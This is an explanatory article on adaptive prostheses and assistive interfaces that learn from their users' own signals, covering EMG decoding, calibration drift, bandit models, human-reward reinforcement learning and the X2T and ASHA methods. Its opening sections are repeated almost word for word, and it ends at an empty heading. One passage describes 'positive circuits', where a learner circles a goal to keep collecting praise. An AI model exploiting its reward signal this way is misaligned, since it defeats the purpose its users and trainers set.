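# Learning rewards from the user's own signals in adaptive prostheses and other assistive interfaces

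## How a prosthesis reads its user, and why it receives no reward

A powered arm prosthesis is an artificial hand or arm moved by electric motors. Most use electromyography (EMG), the recording of electrical activity in muscles, for control. The wearer contracts muscles in what remains of the arm, electrodes pick up the activity, and a small computer turns it into movement. Some newer controllers use machine learning for that last step. Powered prostheses are one kind of assistive interface. Others include eye-operated keyboards and brain-computer interfaces that translate brain activity into the motion of a cursor or a robotic arm.

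In all these devices, the user's signals change over time, so a good device has to keep learning, which requires some measure of whether its last choice was right. A chess program can use the result of the game, but when a prosthetic hand opens although its wearer meant to close it, the controller receives only more muscle activity. Researchers have therefore looked for a measure of success in the user's own signals. Following a single movement through the device shows why this is both tempting and hard.

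### From muscle to motor

The standard clinical arrangement uses two muscle groups. *Upper limb prostheses* (Fricano, Viva and colleagues, 2026), a review of hand, wrist and elbow devices, describes electrodes inside the socket (the cup that fits over the residual limb), placed over the muscles that once bent and straightened the wrist. Contracting one group closes the hand and contracting the other opens it, and a stronger contraction drives the motor faster. Two muscle groups can control only one movement and its opposite at a time, so the wearer has to switch modes before using a different grip, often by tensing both groups at once (a co-contraction). The review describes this switching as slow and mentally tiring.

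Pattern recognition removes the need for switching by reading several muscles together. Suppose a prosthetic hand can open, close, rotate in and rotate out. Ottobock, a German manufacturer, tells clinicians in its guide to the Myo Plus controller that a hand with powered rotation needs exactly these four patterns. To pick up a cup, the wearer tries to close the missing hand. The forearm muscles that used to close it still contract, in a different combination from the one for opening or rotating.

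The details of the next steps vary, but *Visual Feedback of Pattern Separability Improves Myoelectric Decoding Performance* (Yang, Lévay and colleagues, 2025) used a typical design. Twelve able-bodied people wore a prosthetic hand strapped to the arm. An armband with eight channels recorded the EMG, and software cut the recording into overlapping windows of 200 milliseconds. From each window it computed features, which are numbers that summarise the signal. The simplest is the mean absolute value, the average size of the signal regardless of its sign. A classifier then assigned the window to a movement. This study's classifier first compressed the features with linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which the movements differ most relative to the scatter within each movement. In that compressed space, it drew a line from the average point for "rest" to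 the average point for each movement. It assigned each new window to the movement with the nearest line.

That settles which movement, and the strength of the contraction settles how fast. Hariri, Englehart and Scheme (2026), in *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control*, give an explicit rule from a task in which people steered a cursor with their forearm muscles. If m is the strength of the current window, the speed as a fraction of the maximum is

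s = min(1, max(0, (m − θ_lo) / (θ_hi − θ_lo))).

The cursor stays still when contraction strength is below the lower threshold θ_lo and moves at full speed when it is above the upper threshold θ_hi. Between the two, cursor speed increases linearly with contraction strength. The thresholds lie 10% and 70% of the way from the weakest to the strongest contraction recorded for that movement. The system took a new window every 25 milliseconds, so it made forty decisions a second. Several bad decisions in a row make the cursor jerk or overshoot.

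Some controllers replace the classifier with regression, which outputs a continuous value for each joint instead of picking one movement from a list. The hand can then close and rotate at the same time. *Emerging Frontiers in Robotic Upper-Limb Prostheses* (Abdikenov, Zholtayev and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 system of this kind that handled two joints.

### Calibration and drift

A classifier needs examples with known answers, which come from a calibration session in which the user performs instructed movements. A screen shows "close", the wearer tries to close the hand, and the software labels the next few seconds of EMG "close". Hariri and colleagues recorded six three-second contractions of each movement. Yang and colleagues had people repeat the movements with the arm in several positions, because the same intention produces different muscle activity when the arm is raised or stretched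 out.

The examples then go out of date as the user's signals change over time, which is called drift. Fricano and colleagues list sweat, electrodes that shift in the socket, muscle fatigue and arm position as ordinary causes. The user's own learning also causes drift. In the geometric picture above, the cloud of points that the wearer produces when trying to close the hand moves, while the line for "close" stays where calibration put it. Once the cloud lies nearer to the line for "rotate in", the hand rotates when the wearer means to close it. A frozen classifier cannot correct for this, so its errors accumulate until the wearer calibrates again. Syfrah (2025) lists a trial whose main outcomes include how many times a day prosthesis users have to adjust their control.

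But the newest evidence complicates the case for calibration. Hariri and colleagues compared three controllers calibrated to the individual with six trained only on recordings of 306 other people. On labelled test data, the best of the calibrated controllers was far more accurate, at 90.6% against 73.1%. In live use, participants reached 67% to 68% of targets with the calibrated controllers and 65% to 73% with the others, which was not a significant difference, and the cursor took straighter paths without calibration. Accuracy on prompted examples may have predicted live performance so poorly because people can correct the cursor when they see it going wrong.

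I would not read this as showing that drift is harmless, because all sixteen participants were able-bodied and each session lasted about an hour.

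## How a prosthesis reads its user, and why it receives no reward

A powered arm prosthesis is an artificial hand or arm driven by electric motors. Most use electromyography (EMG), the recording of electrical activity in muscles, for control. When the wearer contracts muscles in what remains of the arm, electrodes pick up the activity and a small computer turns it into movement. Some newer controllers use machine learning for that last step. Other assistive interfaces include keyboards that people operate with their eyes and brain-computer interfaces that translate brain activity into the motion of a cursor or a robotic arm.

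The signals these devices read from their users change over time, so a good device has to keep learning, and to learn it needs some measure of whether its last choice was right. A chess program can use the result of the game, but when a prosthetic hand opens although its wearer meant to close it, the controller receives only more muscle activity. Researchers have therefore looked for such a measure in the user's own signals.

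### From muscle to motor

The standard clinical arrangement uses two muscle groups. *Upper limb prostheses* (Fricano, Viva and colleagues, 2026), a review of hand, wrist and elbow devices, describes electrodes inside the socket (the cup that fits over the residual limb), typically above the muscles that bend and straighten the wrist. Contracting one group closes the hand and contracting the other opens it. A stronger contraction drives the motor faster. The two groups control only one movement and its opposite at a time, so the wearer has to switch modes to change grip, often by tensing both groups at once (a co-contraction). The review describes this switching as slow and mentally demanding.

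Pattern recognition avoids the switching by reading several muscles together. Suppose a prosthetic hand has four movements: open, close, rotate in and rotate out. This example is invented, but real products come close to it. Ottobock, a German manufacturer, says in its guide to the Myo Plus controller that a hand with powered rotation needs these four patterns. To pick up a cup, the wearer tries to close the missing hand. The remaining forearm muscles then contract in a combination that ideally differs from the ones for opening or rotating.

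Yang, Lévay and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Feedback of Pattern Separability Improves Myoelectric Decoding Performance*, used a typical design for identifying movements from EMG, with twelve able-bodied people who wore a prosthetic hand strapped to the arm. An armband recorded eight channels of EMG, and software cut the recording into overlapping windows of 200 milliseconds. From each window it computed features, which are numbers that summarise the signal, such as the mean absolute value (the signal's average size regardless of sign). A classifier, which assigns each window to a movement, then compressed the features with linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which the movements differ most, relative to the scatter within each movement. In the compressed space, the classifier drew a line from the average point for "rest" to the average point for each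 movement, and it assigned each new window to the movement with the nearest line.

That settles which movement to make, and the strength of the contraction settles how fast. Hariri, Englehart and Scheme (2026), in *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control*, give an explicit rule from a task in which people steered a cursor with their forearm muscles. If m is the strength of the current window, the speed as a fraction of the maximum is

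s = min(1, max(0, (m − θ_lo) / (θ_hi − θ_lo))).

The cursor stays still when the user's contraction is weaker than a lower threshold, θ_lo, and moves at full speed when it is stronger than an upper threshold, θ_hi. Between the two, its speed increases linearly with the strength of the contraction. The thresholds are set 10% and 70% of the way from the weakest to the strongest contraction recorded for that movement. The system takes a new window every 25 milliseconds, so it makes forty decisions a second. Bad decisions show up as jitter or overshoot.

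Some controllers replace the classifier with regression, which outputs a continuous value for each joint instead of picking one movement from a list. The hand can then close and rotate at the same time. *Emerging Frontiers in Robotic Upper-Limb Prostheses* (Abdikenov, Zholtayev and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 system of this kind that controlled two degrees of freedom.

### Calibration and drift

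A classifier needs labeled examples, which come from a calibration session in which the user performs instructed movements. A screen shows "close", the user tries to close the hand, and the software labels the next few seconds of EMG "close". Hariri and colleagues collected six three-second contractions of each movement. Yang and colleagues had people repeat the movements with the arm in several positions, because the same intention produces different muscle activity when the arm is raised or stretched out.

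The examples then go out of date because the user's signals change over time, which is called drift. Fricano and colleagues list sweat, electrodes that shift in the socket, muscle fatigue and arm position as ordinary causes. The user's own learning is another. In the geometric picture above, the cloud of points that the wearer produces when trying to close the hand moves, while the line for "close" stays where calibration put it. Once the cloud is nearer to the line for "rotate in", the hand rotates when the wearer means to close it. A frozen classifier can't correct this, so the error continues until the wearer adapts or calibrates again. One trial listed by Syfrah (2025) measures this burden as a main outcome by counting how many times a day prosthesis users need to adjust their control.

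The newest evidence complicates the case for calibration. Hariri and colleagues compared three controllers calibrated to the individual with six that had learned only from recordings of 306 other people. On labelled test data, the best of the calibrated controllers was far more accurate, at 90.6% against 73.1%. In live use, however, participants reached 67% to 68% of targets with the calibrated controllers and 65% to 73% with the others. The difference between the two groups of controllers was not significant, and the cursor took straighter paths with the uncalibrated ones. Accuracy on these prompted examples may have been a poor predictor of live performance partly because people can correct the cursor when they see it going wrong.

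These results do not show that drift is harmless, because all sixteen participants were able-bodied and a session lasted only about an hour. One of the six uncalibrated controllers kept re-estimating the average and spread of each channel during use, which is a way to follow drift without labels. It did no better late in a block of 36 targets than early, but sweat and electrode shift had only minutes to affect the signals.

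### How many people use these devices, and how many stop

Few people in the United States use a myoelectric prosthesis, meaning one under EMG control. About 41,000 people in the country were living with a major upper-limb amputation in 2005, and later papers still rely on that count. One of them, *Long-term upper-extremity prosthetic control using regenerative peripheral nerve interfaces* (2023), adds that 10% to 25% of people with upper-limb amputations use no prosthesis and that around half of those who do use one have a myoelectric device. Together, these figures imply roughly 15,000 to 18,000 myoelectric users, some fraction of whom have a learning controller.

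Such controllers are nonetheless ordinary commercial products. Medicare, the US public insurer for older and disabled people, introduced a billing code for pattern recognition in April 2025, with an average fee of $28,931.56, according to The O&P EDGE's *CMS Assigns HCPCS Code for Upper-limb Pattern Recognition Prostheses* (2025). To qualify, a controller must combine signals from at least three EMG sites and use machine learning to decode the intended movement. CGS Medicare's *Upper Extremity Prosthetic Myoelectronic Control* (2025) lists three reference products: Coapt's Complete Control Gen2, Ottobock's MyoPlus and Infinite Biomedical Technologies' Sense.

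Many people abandon their prostheses. The usual figures come from an older survey of 25 years of research, which put rejection among adults at 26% for body-powered devices (moved by a cable and harness) and 23% for electric ones. Among children the rates were 45% and 35%. Hariri and colleagues cite 44% in a more recent cohort and name control difficulty and the burden of training among the reasons. Weight, discomfort and the lack of any sense of touch also matter, and a learning algorithm cannot reduce a hand's weight. In the editorial *Beyond the Device*, the rehabilitation physician Toda (2026) argues that two decades of better hardware have barely reduced abandonment, and that training and the patient's part in decisions matter more. If Toda is right, even a controller that learned perfectly from daily use would solve only part of the problem.

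### One choice, one outcome

The simplest mathematical model of a device that learns from use is the contextual bandit. In each round, the device receives a context x, chooses an action a from a fixed list, and receives a reward r for that action. In the four-movement hand, the context is the set of EMG features, the actions are the four movements, and the reward is 1 if the wearer wanted the chosen movement and 0 otherwise. The device's policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose an action from the context. The value of a policy, V(π), is its average reward, which here is the share of movements that are correct.

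Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, the paper that formalised learning without a visible reward, contrast this model with supervised learning, the method behind calibration. Suppose the wearer means "close" and the hand opens. The difference lies in what the learner receives afterwards:

| Setting | Open (the action taken) | Close | Rotate in | Rotate out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
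| Calibration, with a label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Contextual bandit | 0 | no information | no information | no information |
| Daily use | no score, only the wearer's reaction | no information | no information | no information |

A label shows what reward each possible action would have earned, but a bandit reward covers only the action taken. The device may learn that opening was wrong without learning which movement would have been right, so it has to try other actions at some point. As long as it has these rewards, it can still compare policies it has never run. Suppose the hand picks among its four movements at random for 400 trials. A new policy will agree with the random choice in about 100 of them. If 80 of those earned a reward, the new policy's estimated value is 4 × 80 / 400 = 0.8, where the factor of 4 makes up for the three-quarters of trials in which the random choice differed.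 However, random movements are a serious problem for a person holding a full cup.

Real use also involves sequences of decisions. Picking up a cup takes many, and each one changes the situation for the next. Full reinforcement learning handles this by maximising a sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less, as in r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. The learner then also has to work out which of its earlier actions contributed to a late success. Xie and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each context arrives independently from a fixed distribution. That was reasonable for their experiments, which used images of digits. In a prosthetic arm, however, drift changes the distribution, and mistakes make contexts depend on earlier ones, since a wearer whose hand has just opened by accident will very probably try to close it next.

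### Why daily use supplies neither labels nor a score

During calibration, the software has the right answer because it issued the instruction. In daily use there are no instructions, and only the wearer knows which movement was intended. Sensors in the hand can detect that the fingers have closed around a cup, but they can't determine whether that was the right movement, because a firm grip is a failure if the wearer was trying to let go.

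The wearer could report success directly. In *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents*, Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues (2017) proposed treating the prosthesis as a goal-seeking system, with the user's approval as one possible goal. They suggested that the user could convey approval through the normal channels between person and device or through a separate channel for reward alone. A separate channel gives a cleaner signal, but using it takes attention and often a free hand or muscle, and no one can grade forty decisions a second. Labelling by hand has much the same drawback. Xie and colleagues point out that supervised training of brain-computer interfaces is laborious and can need constant repetition.

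The reward is latent because the device never directly observes whether its action was what the user wanted. Xie and colleagues proposed estimating this reward from whatever the user's body does after the action.

### A command and a reaction in the same muscle

This requires distinguishing two signals. The device reads the control signal before it acts and uses it to infer the intended movement; this signal is the context in the bandit model. The device reads the feedback signal from the user after it has acted. The two signals differ in timing and use, but both may come through the same electrodes.

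Suppose that the wearer of the illustrative hand often tenses the forearm briefly after a wrong movement, as people do when something slips. When the hand opens by mistake and the forearm tightens, the classifier, which sorts forty windows a second, matches the tightening to a movement as it would any other pattern. Because a strong contraction means high speed, the hand may lurch. In a conventional two-muscle hand, the tightening could change modes instead, since tensing both muscle groups together is the usual command for that. When the wearer tries again to close the hand, that contraction is both the next command and evidence that the last movement was wrong. Timing does not cleanly separate commands from reactions either, because a 200-millisecond window can begin before the hand moves and end after it.

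To illustrate with invented numbers how informative such a reaction could be, suppose the hand moves correctly 80 times in 100, and the wearer tenses after 70% of wrong movements and 10% of correct ones. The wearer then tenses after 14 of the 20 errors and 8 of the 80 correct movements, so 14 of the 22 movements followed by tensing, or 64%, are errors. When the forearm stays relaxed, the movement was correct 72 times out of 78, or 92%. This signal is noisy, but a device that collects thousands of reactions could learn a good deal from it. However, the calculation depends on the 70% and 10% rates, which ordinary calibration does not measure. EMG alone does not even show whether a particular wearer tenses after failure or after success.

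## Rewards from buttons, deletions and repeated attempts

One way to avoid this ambiguity is to fix the meaning of a signal in advance. If one key means "good" and another means "bad", the device does not have to learn which reactions follow success, but someone has to press the keys. Researchers first trained simulated prostheses with deliberate approval and disapproval. Later they used things users do anyway, such as deleting a wrong word or trying again, which provide much of the same information with less effort.

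### Training an arm with two keys

In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues used only two keys to teach a simulated arm to respond to muscle signals (EMG). The signals came from one able-bodied person, who repeatedly reached, relaxed and retracted an arm in two recordings of about five minutes, made on different days. A human trainer watched the simulated arm on a screen, with the target posture drawn over it, and could press one key to give a reward of +0.5 or the other to give −0.5. If the trainer pressed neither, the reward was 0.

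The learning method, actor-critic reinforcement learning, has two parts. The actor is the policy, which turns the current situation into a movement. The critic predicts how much reward will follow from that situation. Every 5 milliseconds of the recording, the system went through these steps:

1. It described the situation, s, by the angles of the elbow and wrist and by two EMG signals (biceps minus triceps, and wrist flexors minus wrist extensors).
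2. For each joint, the actor drew a speed, a, at random from a bell curve with average μ and spread σ. Both depend on s.
3. The arm moved, which produced a new situation, s′, and a reward, r.
4. The critic computed its prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). Here V is the predicted sum of future rewards and γ is the discount factor, which was 0.99.
5. The critic moved V(s) in the direction of δ, and the actor moved μ by an amount proportional to δ × (a − μ).

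Suppose, with invented numbers, that the actor's average elbow speed in some situation is 10 units and it tries 14. The critic predicted 0.2 before the movement and predicts 0.3 after it, and the trainer presses "good". Then δ = 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.2, or about 0.6. Since 14 is above the average and the result was better than predicted, the average rises. If the trainer had pressed "bad", δ would have been about −0.4 and the average would have fallen. Good results at speeds close to the average also reduce the spread, while good results at speeds far from it increase the spread, so the arm's movements vary a lot at first and less later.

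No one can judge 200 movements a second, so the system made the reward from each key press fade over the following steps. The published decay factor is 0.01 per step, which leaves 1% of the reward after 5 milliseconds. Human reaction times are much longer than that, so either the number is a misprint or the fading did very little.

Training took 300,000 steps and less than ten minutes of the trainer's time. Afterwards the arm stayed on target for most of the test, including on the recording made on a different day. Pilarski and colleagues plot these results but don't give a number for the error, so it is hard to say how much worse human reward was than the automatic reward they also tried. The automatic reward gave +1 whenever both joints were within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the target. The experiment showed that a person can convey a known posture using two keys. No amputee took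 part, and because the EMG was a recording, nobody had to steer the arm while judging it.

If the trainer stops rewarding a behaviour, the prediction errors grow, the spread σ grows with them, and the arm starts trying different movements again. Pilarski and colleagues present this as a way of detecting that the user wants something new, but they warn that inconsistent feedback could ruin a good policy. In daily use, the arm might become erratic because its wearer got tired of rewarding it.

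### Steering and judging at the same time

A real wearer would have to control the prosthesis and give it feedback at the same time. Mathewson and Pilarski (2016), in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, tested this with one healthy 28-year-old man and a Nao, a small humanoid robot. One of the robot's arms bent and straightened in a fixed rhythm, and the learning system had to make the other elbow copy it. The man flexed and relaxed his wrist in time with the movement while an armband recorded his EMG, and he pressed keys to reward or punish the robot.

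The experiment compared rewards computed from the target angle, rewards from the human alone, and a combination of the two. Human reward alone gave the worst tracking. Adding human reward to a simple automatic one seemed to help, but many runs used a simulated robot or simulated EMG, and one participant is too few to be sure. Mathewson and Pilarski attribute the poor tracking to noise in the human's rewards, and describe doing both tasks at once as mentally demanding. The rewards were less consistent when the participant was distracted or confused about what a press should mean.

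In *Reinforcement Learning based Embodied Agents Modelling Human Users*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2017) then simulated everything, including the human, so that they could vary the feedback. The average error was 0.22 radians without any feedback, 0.12 with the best settings and 0.38 with the worst. Oddly, the simulated human's feedback was correct only 60% of the time in the best case and 90% in the worst. The worst case also had the most frequent feedback and the slowest fading, so a reward for one movement was also applied to many later ones. The comparison rests on only four runs, whose results varied widely, but it suggests that when a reward arrives and how long it lasts can matter as much as whether it is correct. The automatic reward was present throughout, so these figures do not show how well an arm would learn from its user alone.

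*Training an Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Controller for Arm Movement Using Human-Generated Rewards* (Jagodnik, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) applied the approach beyond prostheses, to functional electrical stimulation, which moves a paralysed person's own arm by passing current through the nerves and muscles.

### Why praise is not a clean score

Even attentive people do not reward the same movement consistently, because they judge it against what they have come to expect. A wearer may praise a prosthetic hand for closing correctly when it does so half the time, but say nothing once it does so reliably. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that the ratings people give depend on the agent's current policy. In their test, as described in the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*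 (2021), people rated an agent after watching it behave well, moderately or badly.

This habit harms learning in an ordinary actor-critic. Suppose the critic has learned to expect a reward of 0.5 when the hand closes, and the wearer then stops pressing the key. If we ignore later rewards, δ is now 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the actor becomes less likely to choose a movement that was correct.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues proposed an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) that reads feedback differently. It treats a key press as an estimate of the advantage,

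A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the reward to expect from the policy's usual behaviour there. A positive press then means "better than you usually do", a negative one means "worse than you usually do", and silence means "about the same". The press takes the place of δ, so the human does the critic's job. When the wearer stops praising a reliable hand, the actor receives 0 and stays where it is.

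With this kind of feedback, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. Its inventors used it to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to learning from raw images in Minecraft.

But COACH depends on people intending their feedback the way it assumes. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analysed it under three kinds of feedback: scores for the result, judgements of whether the action was right, and comparisons with usual behaviour. They found that it could reach a suboptimal policy under all three, even the last. They proved that a modified version converges for each kind, but a wearer may drift from one kind to another during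 the same afternoon.

Praise can also reward the wrong sequence of movements. People tend to give more positive than negative feedback, so an agent that values future reward can keep collecting it by repeating a loop of movements. Knox and Stone, who first described the problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call these loops "positive circuits".

Here is an invented example. A robotic hand is three steps from a cup, and the session ends when it gets there. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the cup and −0.5 for each step away. Going straight there earns three rewards of +1. Stepping forward and back again earns +1 and −0.5, over and over. The total value of each plan depends on the discount factor γ:

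| Discount factor γ | Straight to the cup | Forward and back forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 2.89 |
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 25.4 |

An agent that gives most weight to the next reward reaches the cup, while one that gives more weight to later rewards keeps circling in front of it, because reaching the cup would end the praise. A trainer who noticed would presumably change the rewards, but nothing in the learning rule treats the circling as a failure.

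Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied the problem in six experiments, four of them new user studies. For tasks that end at a goal, they found that short-sighted learning worked better. Making the task continue after the goal reduced or sometimes removed the problem, because success no longer cut off future rewards. They also point out that the discount factor of 0.99 in the 2011 arm experiment is less far-sighted than it looks. At 5 milliseconds a step, a reward one second away is discounted to 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its value.

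### Learning from the delete key

A contextual bandit treats each choice separately, so an interface can't gain reward by circling to prolong a task. *X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) used this simpler model for typing, and replaced deliberate praise with the deletions people already make when an interface types the wrong word.

Their method, X2T (short for "x-to-text"), sits on top of an existing interface. The existing interface reads a control signal x, such as a webcam image of the eyes, and assigns a probability to each possible action u, such as typing a particular word. X2T records a reward of 0 if the user deletes the word and 1 if the user leaves it. From these records it trains a neural network to predict the chance that the user will keep a given word after a given signal. It then combines the two:

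probability of action u ∝ (predicted chance of success of u) × (default interface's probability of u).

Suppose the default interface gives "bread" 60%, "butter" 30% and "milk" 10%. But the user has usually deleted "bread" after looking at the screen like this, and the network predicts success rates of 20%, 90% and 50%. Multiplying each pair gives 0.12, 0.27 and 0.05. Dividing these by their sum gives probabilities of 27%, 61% and 11%, so "butter" overtakes "bread". The default interface keeps X2T usable while it has few deletions to learn from.

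X2T requires a user who can delete without going through the interface that is learning, for instance with a physical button, and who usually deletes mistakes and usually leaves correct words alone. The method has no sign ambiguity, because its designers decided that a deletion means failure. It also counts the absence of a deletion as success, so it records any mistake the user doesn't delete as a correct choice.

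### The gaze study

Twelve people with an average age of 21 tested X2T by looking at one of eight words on a screen. For calibration, the webcam recorded 20 images of each person's eyes for each button. Each person then made 250 selections with the default interface, and X2T used the data from these as its starting data. Next, they made 250 more selections with the default interface and 250 with X2T, and half the participants used X2T first. Each selection took about four seconds. The experimenters told participants which word to choose so that the experimenters could measure true accuracy.

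X2T was more accurate than the default interface for 10 of the 12 participants. The two interfaces started out equally accurate, and most of the gap came from the default interface getting worse, possibly because participants moved their heads or the light changed. X2T kept its initial accuracy, so it mainly corrected for drift. A prosthesis needs this too, although the drift here took place over minutes. X2T helped least where the default interface already worked well.

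Participants gave accurate feedback in 98.6% of interactions, either deleting a mistake or leaving a correct word alone. Gao and colleagues also tested less accurate feedback by randomly flipping some of the rewards in the recorded data. X2T beat the default interface across a wide range of error rates and fell behind only when half the rewards were wrong and so carried no information. Random flips are a mild test, though, because a user who always overlooks the same kind of mistake gives consistently wrong feedback, which a network can learn as easily as any other pattern.

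Gao and colleagues also tested whether people had changed how they looked at the screen to suit X2T. They trained and tested X2T on the eye images that the same people had produced while using the default interface, with software supplying the deletions. X2T did worse on these images than it had done live, which suggests that people produced different signals when using X2T and that the difference helped.

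They then ran the default interface on the images produced for X2T. It did worse than X2T on the same images, so they concluded that people had adapted specifically to X2T instead of just becoming easier to read. This second inference is weaker, because X2T might be the better decoder on any images. The case for specific adaptation would be stronger if the default interface also gained less than X2T from the switch to the new images. Replay is also limited because recorded eye images cannot change in response to what the interface does.

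### The brain implant pilot

Gao and colleagues also tried X2T with one person who had a brain implant, a grid of 128 electrodes that records electrical activity from the surface of the brain. X2T chose the intended button in 60.7% of 300 selections, against 46.3% for a default interface. With four buttons, guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The comparison is less direct than these figures suggest. To save the participant's time, software issued the deletions automatically, so the pilot did not test whether a person with an implant can supply them. X2T's formula also gave every button the same prior probability instead of taking its prior from the default interface. The default interface had learned from older recordings, while X2T had 2,913 newer examples. The default interface never chose the top button, probably because the signals or their processing had changed since its training,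 whereas X2T chose it in 70.2% of the cases where the participant wanted it. The pilot is decent evidence that training on recent data marked right or wrong can work better than training on older, fully labeled data.

### Learning from the attempt that finally works

Like any bandit reward, a deletion gives information only about the action taken. That is tolerable with eight buttons, because the device can soon try the others, but a robotic arm with seven joints has far too many possible movements to try them all. *ASHA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) learned more from each button press by assuming that people who fail at a task will try the same task again.

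Before any user is involved, the simulated arm practises a set of tasks, such as flipping each of five light switches. It learns a policy that can carry out any of these tasks when given the task to do, and a code of three numbers that represents the task. When a user arrives, the system only has to learn which gaze signals go with which code. At the end of each attempt, the user presses a button to report success or failure.

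Suppose a user wants to flip the fourth switch. The arm goes to the second switch, then the third, then flips the fourth, and the user presses a button to report success. ASHA treats the fourth switch as the goal of all three attempts. For each moment, it uses the practised policy to work out how the arm should have moved towards that switch, and trains the interface to produce that movement from the user's gaze signal at the time. One press therefore turns the two failed attempts into several seconds of labelled examples. In effect, ASHA recovers the labels that a calibration session would provide, without telling the user what to do.

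Twelve people tested it on a simulated wheelchair-mounted arm, which they controlled by eye gaze through a webcam. Chen and colleagues counted only the first attempt at each task, over 50 attempts lasting about 11 minutes. They also ran simulated users, who allowed them to remove the relabelling of failures and see what it contributed:

| First-attempt success | Switches | Bottles |
|---|---|---|
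| People, random behaviour | 20% | 49% |
| People, calibrated once | 41% | 65% |
| People, ASHA | 52% | 74% |
| Simulated users, calibrated once | 50% | 53% |
| Simulated users, ASHA without relabelled failures | 54% | 55% |
| Simulated users, ASHA | 83% | 79% |

The gains over one-off calibration were statistically significant for people in both tasks, but much smaller than for simulated users. In simulation, almost all of the benefit came from relabelling the failures. One likely reason for the gap is that a simulated user always indicates the target in the same way, apart from random noise, while real participants kept changing strategy. Several exaggerated their gaze when the arm went wrong. One found that the arm never reached the switches on the left, so they looked further left and then tried different corners of the screen, without success. Relabelling still assigns the right goal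 in such a case, but the examples then pair that goal with several contradictory gaze patterns.

The improvement was not clear in participants' own ratings, either. They rated their feeling of control at 4.0 out of 7 with ASHA and 3.0 without it in the bottle task, and at 3.6 and 3.1 in the switch task, but neither difference was statistically significant.

### When people do not try again

The retry assumption held in the experiment because participants had to attempt the same task again after a failure, with the arm returned to its starting area. After five failures, the session moved on to a new task and ASHA learned nothing from those attempts, although they came from the tasks in which it interpreted the user's input least successfully. Participants reached five failures in 20% of switch tasks and 6% of bottle tasks across all the interfaces tested.

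Outside the laboratory, the device isn't told when one task ends and another begins. Someone might fail twice to pick up a cup, give up, and pick up a phone instead. If the device groups the three attempts together, it will label both reaches for the cup as reaches for the phone. The same kind of error happens when the wearer uses the other hand, asks someone for help, or settles for an easier object. Frustrated users probably do this most, so false labels would accumulate when the device is already working badly. To reduce these errors, the device could relabel only attempts that follow each other quickly and start with similar control signals, but it would then discard many real retries.

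### What would count as a deletion for an arm?

On a prosthetic hand, the nearest equivalent to a delete key may be an immediate reversal, such as reopening the hand just after it has closed. Gao and colleagues mention prosthetic limbs as a possible use for methods like X2T, but reopening a hand differs from deleting a word in ways that affect all three of their assumptions.

A reward inferred from whether the wearer reopens the hand depends on the interface, because the command to reopen goes through the controller that is still learning. If the signal for "open" has drifted, the wearer cannot issue the correction, and the device records an unwanted grip as a success.

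Wearers also reopen the hand simply because they have finished with an object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hand closes 100 times, 20 of them by mistake. The wearer quickly reopens it after 18 of the 20 mistakes, but also after 8 of the 80 correct grips, because some tasks, such as pulling a tissue from a box, take only a moment. Ten of the 100 rewards are then wrong. X2T coped with similar error rates when the errors were random, but here eight of the ten errors fall on short grips, so the device may learn to stop closing for brief tasks.

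It can also be unclear what a reversal refers to. X2T made one choice every four seconds and received one piece of feedback on each, but a myoelectric controller that makes forty decisions a second has to group them into movements before it can attribute a reversal to one of them. Reopening a hand also does not restore a dropped glass the way deleting a word restores the text, so after the worst mistakes the wearer may do something other than reverse the movement.

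The wearer's next actions could help identify what the original signal meant. If the hand closes and the wearer immediately reopens it, rotates it and carries on, the signal probably meant "rotate". This approach would combine X2T's use of corrections with ASHA's relabelling, and would produce a label as well as a score. Neither group tested it, and people changing their minds would still be a problem.

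More recent work gives some reason to want such richer signals. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including ratings from 1 to 10 and corrections that supply a better sequence of actions. Several kinds were competitive with each other, and the best one varied with the environment. Software generated all of the feedback and none of the tasks involved an assistive device, so the study did not test which kinds a person wearing a prosthesis could give.

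A separate button or a sip-and-puff switch (a tube that the user sucks or blows into) would avoid most of these problems for people who can spare a movement. For those who cannot, Gao and colleagues suggest training a classifier to recognise feedback in facial expressions or brain activity.

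## Rewards read from brain responses and facial expressions

People who cannot spare a movement to press a feedback button still react when a device makes a mistake. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, can detect part of that reaction. Within a second of seeing what they perceive as an error, people produce a characteristic EEG response called the error potential. This response is involuntary and requires no practice.

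*Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviewed more than a decade of research and found consistent evidence that software can detect the brain's response to an error from a single occurrence. A device can then cancel its mistake or learn to avoid similar ones. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) noted that fewer studies had tried the learning approach.

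### Teaching a robot arm by watching it

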